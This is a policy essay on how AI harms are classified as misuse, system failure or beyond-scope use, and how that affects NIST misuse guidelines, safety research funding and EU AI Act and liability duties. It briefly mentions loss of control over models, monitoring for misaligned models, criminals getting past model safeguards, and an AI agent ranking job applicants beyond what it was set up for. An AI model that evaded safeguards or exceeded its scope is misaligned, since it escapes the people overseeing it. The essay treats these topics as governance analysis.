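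The four areas are also weak evidence that categories steer a developer's work. Shah and colleagues chose them to group risks that "can be addressed through similar mitigation strategies", which reverses the usual order, in which the cause of a risk determines its remedy. The existing safeguards also seem to predate this classification. DeepMind carries out its misuse strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing and protecting models, which it first published in May 2024, almost a year before the paper. The areas may still influence later decisions, since staff who classify a new risk as misuse will probably think first of access limits. DeepMind did not develop its scheme in isolation, since Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the 2019 Lawfare article with a similar division.

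Funding work on one risk can also increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think alignment need not have this effect in principle, and they recommend combining it with robustness, control techniques and especially good governance. If they are right, a developer that budgeted for misuse and misalignment as if they were separate problems could fund alignment work that undoes its work against misuse.

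### NIST's guidelines on misuse

The US government has drafted guidelines, known as AI 800-1, that ask developers for similar work. The US AI Safety Institute, part of a federal agency called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released the first draft in July 2024. Its second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed in January 2025. The second draft covers large general-purpose models that someone could deliberately use to threaten public safety or national security, for instance by developing weapons, attacking computer networks or generating sexual images of children. It excludes accidents, and compliance is voluntary.

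The US guidance sets out seven objectives and 20 recommended practices for developers. Under the guidance, developers should work out before training a model who might misuse it, for what purpose and how much the model would help them. They should then plan safeguards, protect the model from theft, measure its dangerous abilities and have a "red team" try to get past the safeguards. If they cannot manage the risk adequately, they should consider changing or delaying the release. After release, they should monitor use, respond to incidents, protect researchers who report flaws in good faith and publish regular reports.

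The second draft also suggests tasks for eight other groups. Cloud companies can protect the files that contain a model, app stores can forbid harmful uses in their terms of service, and deployers can add safeguards suited to their applications. Government agencies can prosecute offenders. The shortest entry, for users and the public, suggests only that they report misuse and flaws.

In AI 800-1, labelling a harm as misuse does not relieve developers of the work of preventing it. The guidelines attribute the harm to malicious users and don't treat developers as the culprits, but they give developers most of the work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute explains that developers know most about a model's design, can act early enough to affect every later application and control how the model first reaches other people. These reasons concern who can prevent harm, much like those given by the experts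 who rated developers' responsibility for the MIT repository's risks.

### How the drafts changed

More than 70 experts commented on the first draft of NIST's misuse guidelines. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes, including new appendices on testing, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. NIST also adapted the guidelines for developers who release their models openly, and gave more weight to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what a malicious person could already do with other tools. A developer that counts only marginal risk has less to prevent, since a model that gives the same help as a search engine adds almost no risk.

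The tasks for other groups were also mostly new. In the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that deployers, auditors and others play important roles but said they were "not the focus of this document". The second draft gives these groups a little more of the work, although developers remain the main audience.

Another change appears to loosen the guidelines. The first draft asked each developer to define the level of risk it would consider unacceptable for every type of misuse it had identified. The second asks developers to match safeguards to a model's expected abilities, and to weigh costs, benefits and their own tolerance for risk. A developer could follow this advice without fixing in advance the level of risk that would stop a release.

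These changes are difficult to trace to particular comments. NIST's summary mentions the range of commenters but does not attribute any change to one of them. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. IAPS's *Response to the RFC*, a think tank's reply to the request for comments, proposed arranging the objectives by stages of a model's life, and the second draft includes a diagram that does roughly this. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context. The second draft discusses context at several points but does not make this division.

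The guidelines seem to have remained a draft. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and a year later NIST's website still showed the second version. In March 2026, Werner (2024) added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that described the project as active as of August 2025, about seven months earlier. Politics may explain part of the delay. Five days after the draft came out, President Trump revoked a presidential order on AI that the draft cites as one of its legal foundations.

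NIST has continued to work on neighbouring subjects, now under the name "super intelligence", or SI. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a new draft for comment. "Uplift" usually means the extra help an AI system gives someone with a task, so the draft probably develops the idea of marginal risk. Earlier that month, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people about incidents, including harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". NIST has named these causes, but clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users is still among the tasks for future work.

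### Where to stop misuse

Many of AI 800-1's recommendations to developers depend on telling misuse from ordinary use. In the March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information to do this. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may look exactly like a colleague's reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so it could not refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

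Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about disinformation. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise true news stories for someone who planned to present them misleadingly. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did. They recommend placing most defences where the attack takes effect. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

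This dispute is partly between two traditions. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe that safety engineers usually assess a system in the setting where people will use it, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout and the speed limit. The paper calls this "downstream" safety, and uses "upstream" for work on large models that is not tied to a particular application, such as checking whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

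Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so they think models should refuse to produce them. They first put intimate images made without consent in the same group, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person depicted consented. Many developers block all nude images instead, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile sacrifice.

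The correction shows that context is only part of the issue, because a developer can block a use without recognising who is malicious if it is willing to lose the legitimate uses as well. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell call this the misuse-use trade-off in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). They argue that restricting what AI systems can do is justified when other measures are not enough, the potential harm is great and the restriction can be narrow.

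Suppose that 100 of every million requests to a chatbot are malicious, and that a filter catches 90% of these but also blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 90 malicious requests and blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones, or about 111 for each malicious request stopped. Blocking that many legitimate requests for marketing emails to prevent phishing would be absurd, since email scanners can stop much of the phishing later. If each of the 90 requests might contribute to a weapon that could kill thousands of people, most people would accept the inconvenience. Misuse is the right label in both cases, so a developer can't decide from the label alone whether to install the filter.

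The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor mostly builds on such differences. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) accepts that many measures belong downstream but argues that others make sense at the model level, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Technical change has also weakened the argument about context. In the phishing example, the model writes one email and has no other context. An AI agent that also built the fake website and collected the passwords would have access to most of the evidence. But attackers can split a job between several systems, so the argument still applies to many requests.

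Shah and colleagues concede another weakness of safeguards at one company, which is that a malicious user can switch to a less protected system if other developers don't adopt them. This is a reason for common rules and for downstream defences such as email scanners, which work no matter which company's model wrote the email.

The two sides' positions are closer than the titles of their documents suggest. Both drafts of AI 800-1 acknowledge that misuse risk does not come from the model alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify malicious accounts by reviewing hundreds of past requests than to make a model judge each request correctly. They propose requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, describes five practices at leading developers. Only two of them, filtering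 the training data and further training afterwards, change the model itself. The others are monitoring, access control and tests before release.

Monitoring is outside the model, but the developer still pays for it, so where to put a defence and who bears its cost are separate decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor care about both. They warn that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society", because everyone has to learn, for instance, that a realistic video may be fake. They argue that developers are morally obliged to bear part of this cost because they profit from the beneficial uses, but they see no legal way to make developers do so. They also suspect that many people like to think of safety as a property of models because it would make liability simple. A company would pay if its model's safeguards failed, and otherwise owe nothing.

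The label does matter to their argument in one respect. They count some non-malicious conduct, such as cheating on homework, as misuse, and look for defences outside the model. They treat overreliance on flawed models for medical advice as a different problem, and think it makes sense to study the models in that case. If the clinic's overdose counted as misuse because the nurse broke the terms of service, their advice would support checks at the clinic. If it counted as overreliance on a flawed model, their advice would also support testing how chatbots handle units.

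### The AI Safety Fund's grants

Some of the companies that would have to carry out AI 800-1 also pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which was set up in late 2023 and has more than $10 million. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the fund's corporate supporters as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Forum's founding members. The other funders are the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

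The announcement covers a second group of grants, totaling more than $5 million, for 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. The Forum does not sort the projects by cause, but they can be roughly classified by their titles.

| Category | Projects | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6 | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FAR.AI, Nemesys Insights, SecureBio, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
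| System failure | 3 | Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
| Beyond-scope use | 0 | None |
| Unclear | 2 | FutureHouse, Morgan State University |

Misuse has the most projects, but the count could be as low as four or as high as eight, depending on a few judgements. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. Both projects could also concern agents that cause harm without a malicious user. Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity work with and without AI, which could help defenders as much as attackers. The classification of system failures is also uncertain, because two of the three projects concern groups of interacting AI agents, which DeepMind might call a structural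 risk.

The funders invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, rather than on misuse as such. Biosecurity and cybersecurity attract research on malicious people, so the choice of subjects probably explains the majority for misuse. Training for nurses did not obviously fit any of these calls. A call for research on AI in hospitals would have produced a different table, and might have paid for work on dosing errors.

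Most of the misuse projects measure risks or test safeguards. Of the six, only the California Institute of Technology's project, on detecting biological threats, has a title that clearly describes a defence that could work outside an AI model. That is a small share for the approach Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, though the announcement gives only the projects' titles, not the amount each received. The count also omits the fund's first group of grantees, so it covers at most about half of the fund's money.

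### What companies publish and what they spend

Developers' research papers give a broader view of their priorities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to sort them by topic, and divided the credit for a paper when its authors came from several institutions.

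Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on pre-deployment work, mainly alignment and testing. They used two AI models to check the papers on testing and estimated that only 15% to 35% dealt substantially with systems already in use. Universities now do nearly all the research on bias. Only four papers in the collection addressed content moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely.

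They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems after deployment.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Hallucination and other errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |
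| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

These subjects account for 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers. The percentages are shares of all generative AI research, not just safety research. Safety and reliability made up only 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

Universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every company paper, but the ratio varied by subject. It was almost 6 to 1 in medicine and close to even for hallucination and other errors. Companies have a commercial reason to study errors, since customers will pay for a more accurate model. They have less reason to publish research on how their products mislead patients. Companies also published three times as many papers on errors as on misinformation, spam and phishing, which gives little support to the idea that they see AI harm mainly as misuse. However, some of their work on alignment and testing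 must also concern malicious users.

Strauss and colleagues contrast this with what companies disclose about harms, which they describe as almost entirely about malicious use. For example, they criticise Anthropic for documenting how people used its Claude models for fraud and malware but not investing proportionately in research on safeguards after deployment. They attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy of existential risk that locates the danger in the model itself. The second explanation resembles Stone's theory, because in both a story about causes directs what people do. But the paper counts do not distinguish between the two explanations, because alignment work can make a product more useful as well as safer.

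Publications are also an imperfect measure of effort. A team that closes fraudsters' accounts may never write a paper, and a company might keep its methods secret so that fraudsters can't evade them. Strauss and colleagues note signs that Google DeepMind has been publishing less for competitive reasons. Their keyword search would miss a medical paper that used none of the search terms, and their data end in March 2025. GovAI's later survey confirms that leading developers monitor use and control access, but it lists these practices without measuring how much effort goes into each.

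Budgets would settle much of this, but none of these documents gives a developer's spending on misuse, misalignment or ordinary errors. Universal adoption of AI 800-1 would not fill the gap, because it advises developers to plan the resources they need and to publish their test results and safeguards, but not to publish what they spend. Some costs would also be difficult to divide by cause. If developers use the same system to monitor for malicious users and misaligned models, as DeepMind's plan allows, they would have no obvious way to decide how much of its cost to assign to misuse.

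## The EU AI Act and use beyond the intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to causal categories, whereas NIST's guidelines are voluntary and a company can rewrite its own research plan. Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk", including tools for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider says it is for, so using it for another purpose can shift duties from one company to another before anyone is harmed.

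The concept of "intended purpose" is older than any of the AI taxonomies. *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, an MLex article republished by CEE Legal Matters, traces it to EU product safety law. Lawmakers took an existing category, designed for products such as machines and toys, and applied it to software with a much wider range of uses.

### From definitions to duties

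*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation are the evidence of that intention. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This definition does not require malice, so the Act's "misuse" is closer to beyond-scope use than to misuse in the strict sense.

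The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout the system's life. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the provider must:

1. identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate and evaluate the risks from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse
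3. evaluate other risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale
4. adopt measures against the risks identified in the first step

The article seems to require providers to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as evaluate them. Read literally, the fourth step leaves out misuse, but a later paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks evaluated in all these steps. Otherwise, a provider could study and record a foreseeable misuse and do nothing about it, and the evaluation would have little point. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also interprets the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply state-of-the-art measures. Under either reading, the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical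 information, so it excludes a risk that only better management at the customer's office could reduce.

Deployers have fewer obligations than providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and a deployer that uses one to help make decisions about people must tell those people. The provider's instructions therefore describe the product and also determine much of what the deployer is legally required to do.

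Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same applies if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

François and colleagues count use outside a system's intended scope as unintentional harm, regardless of who might have foreseen it. Under the Act, foreseeability and a change of purpose have separate consequences, and a single action can involve both.

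### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose a furniture company licenses a general chatbot to help its staff write letters. The chatbot's developer is the provider, and the company is the deployer. Neither has the duties for high-risk systems, because the chatbot is not one, but the developer has separate duties for the underlying model.

The personnel manager then builds a small tool on top of the chatbot. It takes a job description and a batch of CVs, sends them to the chatbot with fixed instructions, and returns a ranked shortlist. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, considers almost the same case and concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the chatbot's purpose,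 even though nobody altered the model.

| Situation | The chatbot's developer | The furniture company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff draft letters | Provider of an ordinary system | Deployer of an ordinary system |
| Company builds the ranking tool; the developer had limited the chatbot's purpose but not ruled out high-risk changes | No longer the provider of that tool; must share documents, known failure modes and access for testing | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system |
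| Same, but the developer had clearly ruled out high-risk changes | No longer the provider; no duty to help under Article 25(2) | Provider and deployer, without that help |
| Developer sells the chatbot for recruitment | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |

In the second and third rows, the company has to assess the tool's risks, test it against performance measures chosen in advance, document it and put it through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The company also has a deployer's duties towards the applicants, including telling them that the tool is helping to decide about them. Before the change, the Act's high-risk rules gave applicants no protections.

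Foreseeability matters most in the last row. A developer that sells software for ranking applicants can foresee that a busy recruiter will reject the bottom half of the list unread, even if the instructions say to read every application, so it must evaluate that risk in advance. The recruiter's employer has its own duty to follow the instructions. Both companies can therefore be at fault for the same rejected applicant, but a taxonomy that allows only one cause per incident would force a choice between them.

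It matters much less in the first row, because Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. The developer of a general chatbot may know that personnel managers will give it CVs, but does not have to carry out a risk assessment for that reason alone. *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) notes that foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose.

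A provider can also protect its customers by anticipating changes to the system. A modification counts as "substantial" only if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the first conformity assessment. CERRE describes a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs and later uses it to consider existing employees for promotion, with new data and a feature that analyses videos. If the vendor's assessment did not cover these changes, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider; otherwise it probably hasn't. CERRE points out that vendors can therefore choose how much of the later burden falls on their customers.

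This is the clearest case so far of a category affecting who is responsible. The furniture company has the same staff, chatbot and budget before and after it builds the tool, and the change of purpose alone makes it a provider. However, this comparison is between two rules as written, and no authority has yet applied them to a real employer.

### The advantage of a narrow purpose

The developer has a reason to prefer the third row of the table to the fourth, because a sentence in its terms of service that forbids use in recruitment could spare it the high-risk duties and the duty to help customers who ignore the ban. According to CEE Legal Matters, some providers of general-purpose systems had begun to add such restrictions well before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The category had thus already changed companies' terms, but the new clauses do not fund any testing.

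Customer demand somewhat limits this strategy. Dessislava Savova, a lawyer at Clifford Chance, told MLex that the most advanced corporate customers already study the acceptable uses when they negotiate a licence. A chatbot is worth less to a large employer if its terms forbid personnel work. MLex raises the possibility that a developer could forbid CV screening for everyone except a few valuable clients. It is unclear whether the whole product would then be high-risk or only the version those clients use.

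The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits how far a provider can disclaim high-risk uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the system's intended purpose as including them, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the banned use. For example, if a developer forbids CV screening in its licence but shows a recruiter in its advertisement, CV screening would probably still count as part of the system's intended purpose.

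DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads the draft as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It notes that many providers advertise their products for personnel work, legal research and public-sector decisions. WSGR Data Advisor advises providers to avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they want to sell a high-risk system. A provider could follow that advice by editing its brochures, but its customers might still use the system to screen CVs.

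The draft repeats that foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, but it also uses foreseeability as a reason to extend the intended purpose of a vaguely described system. CV screening may therefore count as an intended purpose even if the provider never mentions it.

If authorities follow the draft, the second row of the table may rarely apply to general chatbots. A developer that does not exclude high-risk uses is likely to be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. A developer that excludes them clearly enough to avoid this probably also has no duty to cooperate, so it would not have to share its documents with the companies most likely to need them. A developer of a narrower product, such as a tool for writing letters, could still have that duty.

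The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation.

### Burdens on deployers and blind spots for providers

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called the change-of-role rule a potential "massive time bomb" in the MLex article, because companies could become providers without realising it. One employee who pastes CVs into a chatbot against company policy might be enough to make the company a provider. The company would learn of it only when a rejected applicant asked what data it held. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a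 firm with a turnover of €5 million would face a fine of at most €150,000.

Much depends on how closely the chatbot's work has to be connected with the decision. According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final choice. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists candidate rankings and scores among the tools covered, so the furniture company's shortlist is an easy case. CERRE gives two harder ones. In the first, personnel staff rank candidates themselves but ask a general chatbot to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. In the second, university teachers use one to write sample solutions and then mark exams by hand. The Act has an exception for preparatory tasks, but the provider makes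 the first assessment of whether it applies, and an authority may disagree.

CERRE warns that if the threshold is low, many ordinary deployers would become providers of high-risk systems. That would burden a small employer with duties designed for a software company. If the threshold is high, an employer could let a chatbot's summaries decide who gets an interview and claim they were only preparation. Applicants care about the system's influence on the decision, which is a good reason to prefer the test in the draft guidelines, but a small firm will find that influence difficult to measure.

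Providers have the opposite complaint, that a company offering a general-purpose system over the internet may have thousands of business customers and little idea what they build. CERRE observes that a customer who changes the system's purpose apparently has no direct duty to tell the original provider, and asks whether a provider that bans high-risk changes needs technical safeguards to make the ban effective. CERRE's series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, who bear no responsibility for its conclusions. The problem is real, but developers can detect some uses. GovAI's survey found that leading developers already monitor their models for malicious use, and a steady stream of CVs should be easier to recognise than a disguised phishing campaign, though customers may reasonably object to a provider reading their job applicants' data.

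Risk can also rise when nobody has changed a system's intended purpose. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of surgery. The second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, the third uses it to decide when to alert ward staff, and the fourth allocates beds based on the third's alerts. The first vendor then releases a planned and declared update that improves its model for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but it slightly changes what the scores mean, so the anaesthesia and alert systems may be working outside the range for which their vendors tested them. Patients may therefore face more risk even though every vendor has met its duties.

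AI agents raise a similar difficulty. An agent with access to a company's files might rank job applicants as one step in a larger task, although no one set it up for recruitment. CERRE considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this case, because the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour. The term "beyond-scope use" implies a human user, and the Act has no obvious rule for a system that exceeds its scope on its own.

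### General-purpose models and pathways to harm

The Act treats models separately from the systems that people build with them, and for models a company's role depends on computing power instead of purpose. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains how this threshold can shift responsibility from the original provider. If the furniture company trained the model further on a few thousand old CVs, it would fall far below the threshold but would still be the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

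Developers of the most capable models also have to manage "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories should model systemic risks by specifying the pathways through which a risk from their AI model could materialise. For example, an unskilled criminal might get past the model's safeguards, obtain working attack code and use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

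The code requires this work for four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The first, third and fourth involve mainly malicious people, and loss of control is a system failure. The code's list of sources of risk is broader. It includes what the model can do, its tendencies (such as unreliability or conflict with human intentions), and the setting in which people use it. The setting includes the number and motives of malicious actors, weak human oversight, and inappropriate use, such as applying a model to a task that does not match its abilities. All three main causal categories therefore appear in the code, and a single pathway can contain several of them. The developer in the hospital example can ask where a measure would interrupt the sequence without first deciding whether the attack was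 misuse or a failure of the safeguards.

There is little evidence in the code that a published taxonomy shaped this list. Its appendix bases the four risks on the Act and "international approaches", without crediting the MIT repository or the International AI Safety Report by name. CSET has proposed its own six mechanisms as an aid to risk modelling, but that does not show that anyone has adopted them.

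The Act's influence on risk taxonomies is easier to see than their influence on the Act. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, built a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks to help companies document high-risk systems. They took the Act as their main source, along with international standards, and revised the vocabulary as the Act's text went through seven versions between 2021 and 2024. They cite the MIT and CSET taxonomies as related work.

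The code also contains something close to a budget rule. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the code's eighth commitment, which requires a developer to assign people to oversee risk, own it, support and monitor its management, and check that the arrangements work. The developer must give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment ties this money to responsibilities inside the company and leaves the developer to decide how much to spend on countering malicious users and how much on preventing the model from misbehaving.

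### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's duties are meant to prevent harm, while the new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for it. EU countries must apply the directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

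A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children. A manufacturer therefore can't defeat a claim just by showing that someone used the product in a way the instructions forbade.

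The clinic's overdose would fit this law fairly well if the clinic were in the EU and the chatbot were new enough to be covered. The child was physically injured, so the family could claim compensation from the developer. The family would have to convince a court that people are entitled to expect a general chatbot to get units right, even in a task that its terms forbid. The developer would answer that it was unreasonable to use a letter-writing tool to work out a child's dose. If the court found the chatbot defective, the nurse's mistake would not reduce the child's compensation, because under the directive a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party contributed to the damage. The developer might recover some of the money from the clinic under national law. An injured person's own fault can reduce the award, so a patient who put the same careless question to the chatbot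 directly could receive less.

The directive protects the rejected job applicant much less. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or lost earnings without such damage. The applicant would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

The two laws can also reinforce each other. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A provider that never evaluated a foreseeable misuse of a high-risk medical system might therefore find it harder to defend itself if that misuse injures a patient. However, most of the rules that such a provider would be breaking do not yet apply.

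### Postponed duties and estimated costs

An amendment to the AI Act, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed many of the high-risk duties. National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers the provider's risk management and the deployer's duties, so it also postpones the practical consequences of these duties for a company that changes a system's purpose. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

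The reasons for the delay are largely administrative. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would set out how companies can comply. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. For now, the delay has the same effect as a judgement that beyond-scope use matters less than other causes, although no such judgement was made. The furniture company could build its ranking tool now and have none of the Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027. Even after that, systems on the market before that date generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly.

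The Commission's 2021 impact assessment and its commissioned study, led by the think tank CEPS, come closest to estimating the cost of each role. Both estimated the costs of the original proposal, which lawmakers later changed.

| Role | Task | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000 | €6,000 to €7,000 |
| Provider | Verifying that the system complies | €3,000 to €7,500 |
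| Provider without a quality management system | Setting one up | €193,000 to €330,000, then about €71,400 a year |
| Deployer | Staff time for human oversight | €5,000 to €8,000 a year |

On these figures, a provider with a quality management system would pay €9,000 to €14,500 for each high-risk system. If the system had 100 customers, that would be €90 to €145 per customer, while each customer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on oversight. Customers could therefore bear most of the total cost, even though providers have more duties.

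Using a bought hiring tool would cost the furniture company €5,000 to €8,000 a year in oversight, plus the price of the tool. As the provider of its own tool, with no other customers to share the cost, it would pay €14,000 to €22,500 in the first year, and at least €207,000 if it had to set up a quality management system from scratch. Most small employers would buy the tool or go back to reading CVs. Lawmakers might have wanted improvised hiring software to cost this much more, but the added cost also favours established vendors, which can spread it over many customers.

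*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a more recent and higher estimate to the Commission, of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, but doesn't divide it between providers and deployers. None of the estimates separates the cost of evaluating foreseeable misuse from that of evaluating intended use. A provider would probably do both in the same tests, so the Act attaches costs to being a provider or a deployer but not to any single cause of harm.

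## Driver error or design fault: crashes with driver assistance

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's statement of what a system is for largely determines the obligations of each party. The dispute over Tesla's Autopilot concerns the same kind of statement, but it arose after people had died. Tesla told drivers where to use the system and how closely to watch it, and many of them did otherwise. American investigators, regulators and a jury have had to decide whether the drivers caused the crashes or the design made their behaviour likely. Few disputes over the use of a system outside its stated purpose have produced as much public evidence.

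### What Autopilot does and where Tesla meant it to work

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control keeps a set speed and slows down for the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes the combination as "Level 2" on the scale of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering body. At this level, the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but a person must supervise it constantly.

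The driver's duties are set out in Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). The driver remains the operator of the vehicle, and must keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary. Autosteer is intended for controlled-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps, so there is no cross traffic. (A separate feature for city streets is the exception.)

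A driver can exceed a driver-assistance system's scope by using it in the wrong place, such as a country road with junctions, or by reading messages on a road where it is supposed to work. Tesla and the regulator call both "misuse", but they don't mean that the driver was malicious.

Tesla has also described Autopilot's scope more broadly. Around the time of the recall, the company defended Autopilot by saying that the system "provides safety benefits on all road classes" when used properly, according to EV InFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*. A driver who heard that could reasonably think it was acceptable to use Autopilot on a country road. The EU's draft guidelines on intended purpose address a similar gap between instructions and marketing.

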